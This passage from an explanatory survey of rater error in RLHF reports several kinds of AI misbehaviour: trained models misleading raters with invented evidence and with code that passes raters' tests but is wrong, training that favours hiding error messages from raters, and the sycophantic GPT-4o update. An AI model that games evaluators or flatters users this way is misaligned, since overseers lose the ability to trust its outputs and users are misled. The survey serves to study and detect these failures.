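With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, A wins 74% of labels instead of 90%. The Bradley–Terry model converts a win rate into a score gap by taking log(rate / (1 − rate)), so the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher, and rearranging the formula shows why:

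observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the observed rate stays on the same side of one half as p, so enough labels will still identify the right winner. By the earlier sample-size formula, a flip rate of 20% multiplies the number needed by 1/0.6², or about 2.8.

Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. A gap of 0.41 (a 60% preference) falls to 0.24, while a gap of 4.60 (a 99% preference) falls to 1.35. Noisy labels therefore hide much of the difference between a poor answer and a terrible one.

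The smaller gaps also weaken training. Under the penalised objective given earlier, optimal training multiplies the model's starting odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β). If β is 1, the clean labels multiply these odds by nine, and the noisy ones by only 2.8. A developer can partly make up for this by lowering β.

### An error that few raters notice

Suppose instead that raters who notice report B's false claim prefer A 95% of the time, while the others, who see a plain report next to a polished one, prefer A 35% of the time. If a share q of raters notices, then

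A's win rate = 0.95q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.35 + 0.60q

| Raters who notice | A's win rate | A's lead in score | A is ahead after 101 labels | A is ahead after 1,001 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 53% | 0.12 | 73% | 97% |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 47% | −0.12 | 27% | 3% |
| None | 35% | −0.62 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The threshold is 25%. Above it, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be right, and below it, more likely to be wrong. At 20%, a single label favours A, the correct choice, nearly half the time, but the majority of 1,001 labels almost never does.

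A project might well collect one label on each of 1,001 pairs in which a polished report has a false central claim and a plain one doesn't, although no project collects 1,001 labels on one pair. The reward model learns what the preferred reports have in common, such as a summary box and a confident figure, and uses those features to score reports that no rater has seen.

The more persuasive the faulty report is, the more raters must notice its error for the correct report, A, to win a majority. If u is A's win rate among raters who miss the error and v is its win rate among those who notice, more than (½ − u) / (v − u) of the raters must notice. With v at 95%, if better presentation of the faulty report cuts u from 35% to 20%, the required share rises from 25% to 40%.

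### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general theory of raters who lack information. Their raters see an observation o, such as the log of an AI system's work. They form a belief about the possible courses of events s behind it, and prefer whichever observation has the higher expected value under that belief. Leaving out a scaling constant, the model is

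P(o preferred to o′) = σ(V(o) − V(o′)), where V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to s after seeing o, and G(s) is what s is really worth to the rater.

Suppose report A is worth 5, and report B, which is polished, is worth 8 if its central claim is true and −10 if it is false. A rater who can't open the study and puts the chance of a false claim at 10% values B at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10) = 6.2, and so tends to prefer it to A. This is sensible reasoning, and the rater would favour A only if the chance of a false claim seemed higher than one in six. But B's claim is in fact false, so standard RLHF treats B as worth 6.2 when it is really worth −10.

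Training on such labels rewards outputs for how good they look. Lang and colleagues measure the discrepancy with two quantities: overestimation, which is how far an output's apparent value exceeds its real value, and underestimation, which is how far it falls short. They then define two failures by comparing the trained model with the best possible one:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The trained model has more overestimation on average and looks better to raters.
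- **Overjustification.** The trained model has less underestimation on average but is worth less.

Report B is an example of inflation. Overjustification can occur when raters are too suspicious. If a rater thinks half of all unverified figures are false, a polished report with a true claim seems worth −1 when it is actually worth 8. A model could reassure this rater by filling the report with tables copied from its sources. If the tables remove all doubt but reduce the report's actual value to 4, the rater values it five points more than before, even though it is four points worse.

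Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur under certain conditions. What raters see has to follow from what happened without any randomness, and the model that looks best must differ from the one that is best, with neither tying for the other's title. The argument is short, because

apparent value = real value + overestimation − underestimation

The trained model has a higher apparent value than the best model but a lower real value. The gap between apparent and real value, which equals overestimation minus underestimation, must therefore be larger for the trained model, so it must have either more overestimation or less underestimation than the best model. "Deceptive" here means that the model's behaviour produces a false belief, and the proof does not require any intention to mislead.

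In their examples, a system installs software while the rater sees only its log. If the rater is not suspicious enough of a silent log, training favours a command that hides error messages. If the rater is too suspicious, training favours a verbose log that the rater would rather not read. In simulations, the system changed its behaviour at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted. The rater was also simulated, with fixed values and no sources of error except missing information and random choice, so the experiments test the mathematics rather than human behaviour.

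The paper also mentions an idealised exception in which raters who knew exactly how the trained model behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would value its work correctly on average. This suggests telling raters how often a system's claims have failed past checks. In the example, a rater who learned that 30% of such polished reports had false central claims would value B at 2.6 and prefer A.

### Preferences that the labels can't reveal

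A developer who knows what raters believe can sometimes correct for their errors. If a rater approves of report B while believing its claim is true, the developer can infer that the rater values polished reports with true claims, and can reward those in training. But Lang and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of raters' beliefs and unlimited labels may not determine what raters value.

In the example, the rater's choices depend only on the average 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10) = 6.2. A rater who valued the report at 6.2 whether its claim was true or false would make the same choices, so we can't tell from the labels whether the rater minds false claims. In matrix notation, two value functions G and G + G′ produce the same labels whenever B·G′ = 0, where B is the table of beliefs. If the task allows any nonzero G′ that meets this condition, the feedback leaves the true values ambiguous.

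If some raters saw report B with the study attached, their choices would reveal the −10 directly. Estimating two unknown values requires at least two groups of raters with different beliefs.

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training on four toy versions of the software tasks. Belief-aware training found the best behaviour in three of them, and standard training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the labels had left the raters' values ambiguous there too. They also prove that small mistakes about raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes about their values, provided those values are not already ambiguous.

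Nobody forms a belief about every possible course of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as "the central claim is true" or "the layout is clear". In this model, a rater's judgment is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present. If raters' beliefs about the outputs they see vary enough to cover every possible combination of features, their judgments determine the value of each feature.

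If raters always believe that well-presented reports are accurate, the developer cannot tell how much they value presentation and how much they value accuracy, no matter how many labels they provide. A similar problem occurs in regression when two predictors always move together. To separate the two values, the developer has to show raters some polished reports that the raters know are false and some plain ones that they know are true.

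Lang and Forré also allow an approximate model of beliefs instead of an exact one, provided it can represent every set of values and judgments that the true model allows and is itself free of ambiguity. They suggest building one from a large AI model's internal representations, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this.

Raters can err even when they have seen the whole output. *RLHS* (2025) considers people who misjudge what will happen after they act on an answer. For example, a health official might read all of report B, approve it, and learn that it was a bad guide only when admissions don't fall. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats the problem as a game between an AI agent and a monitor with partial evidence.

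### When raters want different things

Raters can also disagree because they have different tastes or needs. *Diverging Preferences* examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. Raters had opposing preferences, at least one of them more than slight, in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and judged that length contributed to about 40% of the disagreements, and that errors in the answers contributed to 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other.

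The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference, which is plausible for short answers to everyday requests. But they could count only the errors they noticed. If they had compared reports A and B without opening the study, they might well have recorded a disagreement about format rather than an error.

When raters want different things, a reward model that gives each output a single score combines their preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions or what the rater knew. They prove that if the project compares randomly chosen pairs and collects enough labels, the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how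 often it beats the others on average.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose including this information makes an answer one point less valuable to 80% of users and twenty points more valuable to the other 20%. The average value rises by 3.2 points, but only 20% of users prefer the answer that includes the information, so training on their comparisons will remove it.

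Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't show how much the rater stood to gain. Numerical ratings would contain that information if raters used the scale the same way.

The Borda result also qualifies the reassuring conclusion about random error, because error that affects some outputs more than others can reverse the reward model's ranking. Suppose careful raters would prefer report A to report B 60% of the time, and either one to report C 90% of the time. A is technical and hard to judge, so random error flips 40% of the labels in comparisons that include it. A then beats B 52% of the time and C 58%, while B still beats C 90%. In every pair, the majority picks the report careful raters would prefer, but A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 69%, so the reward model scores B higher. Siththaranjan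 and colleagues show that noise preserves the order when it affects every output equally, which isn't the case when some outputs are harder to judge.

A project can partly separate differences in values from differences in information by asking raters to score individual criteria. If two raters both give report B a 4 for accuracy but choose different reports, they weigh accuracy differently. If one gives it a 4 and the other an 8, they disagree about the facts. Kitch and Shah's analysis of conference reviews relies on the same distinction.

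### What each repair assumes

| Repair | Main assumption | Error it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for a known flip rate | Errors are random and equally common everywhere | Errors that most raters share |
| Estimate each rater's reliability | Most raters are right, or a trusted reference shows who is | Errors that only a minority notices |
| Predict a range of scores | Disagreement marks the outputs that need care | Errors that nobody notices |
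| Add a margin | Strong or unanimous preferences deserve more weight | Confident mistakes |
| Model raters' beliefs | The developer knows what raters believed | Differences in value that no label reveals |

Solving the earlier formula for p corrects for random flips and gives (observed rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With a flip rate of 20%, this turns 74% back into 90%. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of direct preference optimization that adjusts its loss on the same assumption of random flips. But if A wins only 47% of labels because few raters noticed B's error, the same correction lowers the estimate to 45% and widens B's reward lead from 0.12 to 0.20.

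### Estimating who is reliable

Instead of using one error rate for everyone, a developer can estimate a rate for each rater. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, do this for chatbot users, who receive answers from two models of different strength. They assume that a user prefers the stronger model's answer with probability

½ + η(p − ½)

where p is the rate for a fully attentive user and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. This is the flip model again, with η = 1 − 2ε. Users who choose the stronger model no more often than chance get a low η, and the developer discards their labels.

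A user's choices alone aren't enough to estimate both how often the user pays attention and the true rate, which is how often an attentive user would pick the stronger model. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, the user may always be attentive and the true rate 60%, or the user may be attentive 20% of the time and the true rate 100%. Cai and Li suggest having experts estimate the true rate from a few dozen examples. In their main tests, keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate by one to six percentage points. The users were simulated, and the inattentive ones chose at random, as the method assumes. Cai and Li acknowledge that real users may pay less attention when answers are long.

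Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, need no stronger model as a reference. They assume that each pair has a hidden true preference and give every rater a table of probabilities for reporting A, B or a tie in each case. An algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates the true preference for each pair from the votes, giving more weight to raters it currently considers reliable.
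2. It updates each rater's table according to how well the rater's votes match those estimates.

Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree, though an evenly split pair still gets half the maximum weight. Huang and colleagues report that this works better than standard methods.

The algorithm depends on raters making errors independently. Suppose five raters compare A and B, and only the one who opened the study chooses A. If the algorithm estimates that each rater is 80% accurate and ignores ties, the odds in favour of B are (0.8/0.2)⁴ to (0.8/0.2), or 64 to 1, which is a 98% probability that B is better. The algorithm then lowers its accuracy estimate for the rater who opened the study. After many such pairs, that rater's vote counts for less even on pairs where the others are split.

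Hosseini and colleagues go further and allow a rater's weight to be negative. They replace the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with α × gap, where α is each rater's trust value. A value near zero gives the rater's labels little influence, and a negative value reverses them, so the model can still learn from someone who consistently chooses the worse option. But reversing the signs of all scores and trust values predicts the labels equally well, so the method needs a reliable majority to identify which options are better. In tests on artificial data with such a majority, it identified them correctly about 99% of the time. On a dataset made up mostly of pairs like A and B, it would reverse the labels of the raters who check sources.

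In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving consistent raters more weight. They also propose separating the disagreement that comes from raters who contradict themselves from the disagreement between consistent raters, which they attribute to preference. But raters who always open the study and raters who never do may both be consistent. Their disagreement about B would then count as a difference in preference, although a single fact could resolve it.

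### Predicting a range instead of a score

A distributional reward model predicts both an average score and how widely raters' views vary around it. The simplest version is Thurstone's formula with a separate mean μ and standard deviation σ for each output:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

*Diverging Preferences* tested whether such models can identify pairs on which raters strongly disagree. The detection score in the table is the chance that a model ranks such a pair as more contested than one on which raters agree, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

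| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Predicting the spread did not reduce accuracy, but a detection score of 0.62 is too low to identify contested pairs reliably. The predicted spread could still help a project decide which pairs to buy extra labels for.

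Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread to make a reward model more cautious. They combined labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness without marking which was which, then tested the reward model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score in 25% of cases. A distributional model did so in 32% of cases when they used its average score, but in only 13% when they used the bottom end of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

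This caution could help with report B if a minority of raters notices the false claim and the model predicts their low scores. If no rater notices it, the model will predict a narrow range of high scores. The caution can also harm minorities, since the model may attribute disagreement about the Pell Grant to the answer that mentions it and score that answer lower.

When the hidden context is available, recording it is better than inferring it from the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model only on the harmlessness labels, and it preferred the harmful answer in just 4% of cases. That model was useless for judging helpfulness, but a developer who knows which labels are for harmlessness and which are for helpfulness can train a model on each set and decide how to combine them.

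### Margins

A margin m makes the reward model separate some pairs more widely than others:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − m)

The Llama 2 paper sets a larger margin when raters call the preference strong. This can move report A ahead of report B. Suppose 20% of raters notice the error, those who then choose A say it is much better (m = 1), and everyone else has only a slight preference (m = 0). The fitted scores put A ahead by 0.06, whereas training without the margin puts B ahead by 0.12. But if the raters who chose B without noticing the error also say their choice is much better (m = 1), B is ahead by 0.49.

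Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimate the margin by having a language model judge each pair ten times, instead of asking people how strongly they feel. They set m to 1 if all ten judgments agree and to 0 if they split evenly. To test the reward model, three people estimated how many of ten users would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On the 100 pairs from datasets used in training, adding the margins barely changed the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates, from 0.73 to 0.75. On the other 50, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49, which is encouraging but uncertain with so few pairs.

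Their margin, m, doesn't depend on which answer the language model chose. If a rater chooses B by mistake and the language model chooses A all ten times, m is still 1, and training pushes B's score further above A's than it would without a margin. A developer could avoid this by using the margin only where the rater and the language model chose the same answer, although its polish may have misled both.

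### Recording what raters knew

Modelling raters' beliefs is the only one of these repairs that directly addresses missing information, but no one has shown how to measure beliefs at scale. Recording what raters saw is an easier start. Suppose the interface logs whether each rater opened the study behind B's central claim, and the 20% who did are the ones who noticed the error. The developer can then see that A wins 95% of the labels from raters who opened the study and 35% of the rest, instead of seeing only the overall win rate of 47%.

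The raters who opened the study may already have preferred plain reports, so the difference alone doesn't prove them right. Telling a random half of the raters what the study measured, as proposed earlier, would show whether that information changes their choices.

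## What training does to the raters' ability to judge

Raters who catch most errors in a model's outputs before training may miss most of the errors that remain afterward, even if they work just as carefully. Training makes the model produce more of the outputs that raters approve, which include both correct outputs and outputs whose errors are hard to see. The raters' error rate on the starting model's outputs therefore tends to underestimate their error rate on the trained model's outputs.

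### Why the old error rate is too low

Suppose half of a model's reports are sound, 45% have an obvious fault and 5% have a hidden one. Raters approve 80% of the sound reports, 80% of those with a hidden fault and 10% of those with an obvious fault. The developer trains the model to imitate only the approved reports, then collects new approvals and repeats the training.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
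|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reports | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Reports with an obvious fault | 45% | 9% | 1% |
| Reports with a hidden fault | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Faulty reports that raters approve | 17% | 43% | 71% |

Raters in this example approve a larger share of the faulty reports because training has removed nearly all the faults they could see, not because their standards have changed. The training was still worthwhile, since far more reports are sound. But a developer who relied on the old 17% approval rate for faulty reports would expect raters to approve a faulty report in 1.7% of all cases, when the true figure is 7.3%.

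The outcome is much worse when the model can't write a sound report, perhaps because it has no access to the evidence. If 90% of its reports initially have an obvious fault and 10% have a hidden one, approval climbs from 17% to 43% to 71% during training, while every report remains faulty.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model adds a second problem because it only approximates the raters' judgments. Training can produce outputs that the reward model scores highly but the raters would not. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the point at which a higher reward-model score means a worse result by the true standard.

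The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model took the place of the raters and supplied the "gold" scores. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and then fell. When they sampled many outputs and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

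R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the starting model's, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF). The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help measurably more than stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, and the curve from reinforcement learning fits them too.

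These experiments don't account for raters' mistakes, because they treat the gold model's judgments as correct by definition. If the gold model ranked report B higher, despite its false claim about hospital admissions, B would count as the better report. To find out whether training also exploits human mistakes, researchers need human raters and an independent standard of correctness.

### Raters before and after RLHF

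In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after RLHF on two tasks where the researchers could establish the right answer.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 3,750 words. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage but had only three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of an average passage at 250 words a minute. The correct answers came from people who had worked without a time limit.

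In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

For each task, raters judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing which model had produced them, and no rater saw the same question twice. Raters earned more for correct judgments. The researchers trained two versions of the passage model, one using a reward model built from people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other using one built from Chatbot Arena votes.

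| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Rater error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so differences between the questions can't make the trained model's wrong answers look more convincing.

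The figures also show where the extra approval went. Raters make two kinds of error, approving a wrong output and rejecting a right one, so

share of all outputs wrongly approved = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2

If correctness stayed flat, the share of programs that raters wrongly approved rose by about 14 points, which accounts for the entire rise in approval. For the first passage model, the share of wrongly approved answers rose by about 11 points but approval rose by only six, so raters must also have rejected more of the right answers.

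Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in errors. Raters used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the version, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programs, where there were only ten raters and the p-value was 0.049.

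### How the outputs misled people

The passage model invented evidence both before and after training, but the inventions were more convincing after training. Before, they were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

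Training made wrong programs harder for raters to detect. Wrong programs from the starting model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, yet only the starting model's program failed the rater's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters depended even more on their tests. They also contained fewer of the common mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

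Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled raters far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Was the test fair?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) give the most detailed criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They set out to build on the study and found problems in its code. During training, the passage model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In their rerun, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

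They then repeated the training with the full passage available to both models. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. But it no longer fell as the reward increased, so they conclude that the misleading behaviour had already gone. This is a strict definition of misleading behaviour, because it requires accuracy to fall. A reward that rises while accuracy stays flat is close to what the original study reported, and only human raters could show whether those outputs were misleading.

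Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human part of the study, and they tested only the version based on Chatbot Arena votes. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to treating this experiment as evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

Wen and colleagues reply that they used a flawed reward deliberately. They say that real raters can't check a long source in the time they have, and that judges in an earlier study of debate hadn't seen the full story either. The critics answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Wen and colleagues defend the shortened passages by saying that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to accept this. They add that the training included no instruction to deceive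 and no direct reward for deception.

The critics seem right about the main point. A model that can't see the evidence can only guess, and training will then favour the most convincing guesses, as in the example where no report could be sound. But the reply is somewhat persuasive for long reports. A language model that writes about low-emission zones may well have read the nitrogen dioxide study, while the reward model usually scores the finished report without opening the study. Neither team tested that combination, because they either gave the passage to both models or kept most of it from both.

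The programming result has different weaknesses. The critics found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and that the limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. They didn't test how much either mattered. The reward is a bigger concern because it wasn't learned from human labels. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with raters' judgments, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. Still, it encouraged programs that pass two easy tests even if they fail the rest, and a developer with a full set of tests would have used them all. The result does show that faults selected to pass those two tests also got past other tests that people wrote later.

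Both tasks used models with seven billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. A stronger model can more often earn approval by being right, but it can probably also hide its errors better when it is wrong. The study therefore gives little idea of how much the results would change with a stronger model, or even in which direction. More time would presumably help raters, but the study didn't vary the time limit or the raters' ability.

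Most experiments with newer models haven't tested whether training on approval makes a model's answers harder to judge. In the debate study by Carro and colleagues, for instance, people with a single Claude Opus 4.5 adviser did no better than chance. This shows that a strong model can leave people unable to tell right answers from wrong ones when it is instructed to argue. To find out whether training on approval makes a model do this without being instructed, the same raters would have to judge the same model before and after training.

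### When agreement wins approval

Sycophancy is seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a mistaken belief. A rater who shares the belief will see nothing wrong with the answer, so sycophancy is a natural place to look for the same effect.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the origins of sycophancy in 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a regression to predict people's choices from these descriptions. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

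They then had people choose between a response that corrected a misconception and a persuasive one that agreed with it. People usually preferred the correction, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. These raters had no internet access and were not the users who held the belief. A user who did hold it might be harder to convince.

Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback on work that users said they liked and repeated more of users' mistakes. But some sycophancy was present before this training began. When the researchers instead sampled many responses and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, some kinds of sycophancy decreased.

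In a more selective test, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses to each misconception and picked the one the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal reward model, which always prefers a truthful response, would have cut this to about 25%. For many of these questions, then, the reward model scored a sycophantic response above the truthful ones available.

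In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) doubt that preference data explains much. They point out that agreeing with a user is often right, since the user's claim may be valid. They used an AI rater that matched human labels about 92% of the time to measure how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, and how often it was less agreeable.

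| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference when the user made a valid factual claim | Difference when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

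In two of the three datasets, people favoured agreement mostly where it was deserved. Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own requests, is the exception, at least on moral and interpersonal questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues that found more sycophancy in preferred responses in four datasets, again by small margins.

Training can amplify a small preference in the labels. In HH-RLHF, when the two responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. A reward model that matched this rate would score the more agreeable response 0.35 higher. By the formula in the previous section, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would then multiply that response's odds by about 35. This exaggerates the effect, because agreeable responses also differ in other ways and the reward model can learn when agreement is deserved.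 But a reward model that learned only a general preference for agreement would also favor agreement with false claims.

AI raters can introduce the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics that rewarded qualities such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that de-emphasized those qualities. The researchers had chosen these qualities because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen qualities increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

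### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by that Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

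Before release, automated evaluations found no serious problem, but no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

That trial could not be an independent check, because it tested whether users liked the model's answers, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same thing. A sycophantic model should do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, even when user trials look good.

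The incident is the best evidence here from a widely used product, but it concerns users rather than paid raters. Users are judging answers about themselves, often on personal matters, and have more reason to enjoy agreement. Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction. The account also comes from OpenAI itself, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

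### Measuring raters during training

A developer can look for these effects before release by testing the raters again at intervals during training:

1. Set aside a few hundred prompts that play no part in training.
2. At each interval, have the starting model and the current model answer them.
3. Mix the outputs, hide which model wrote each one, and give them to raters working under the usual conditions.
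4. Get gold labels for the same outputs from full sets of tests, or from specialists who have the sources and no time limit.

The most important comparison is between growth in approval and growth in correctness. In the programming experiment, approval rose by 14.3 points while correctness barely rose. Adding the reward model's score to the comparison helps locate the problem.

| Reward model's score | Raters' approval | Correctness | Likely explanation |
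|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | Training is exploiting the reward model |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | Training is exploiting the raters |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The model is improving, though its remaining faults may be harder to see |

The share of wrong outputs that raters approve can cause a false alarm if a developer tracks only that measure. In the first example, it rose from 17% to 71% while the model improved greatly. The share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved is less likely to mislead, and it fell slightly, from 8.5% to 7.3%.

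Small tests can reliably detect only large changes. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 48% in the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, a project needs about 150 wrong outputs from each model. If a third of the outputs are correct, that takes about 225 outputs per model. If 90% are correct, it takes 1,500, so the test requires more outputs as the model improves.

Each test of the raters needs fresh outputs from the current model, because the errors that editors planted before training began don't include any new kinds the model has learned to make. The old pairs are still useful as a control. If raters do as well on them as before but worse on the current model's outputs, the outputs have become harder to judge. If raters do worse on both, they may be tired or rushed.

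Detectors that read a model's internal activity may not replace these tests. Wen and colleagues tried one that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model.

The right response depends on which row of the table applies. If the model is exploiting the reward model, new labels on the latest outputs should help, because raters can still see what is wrong. If it is exploiting the raters, the same people working under the same conditions will approve the same faults. In that case, the developer should go back to a version from before approval and correctness diverged and, before training again, give raters the source, the full tests or the extra time they lacked.
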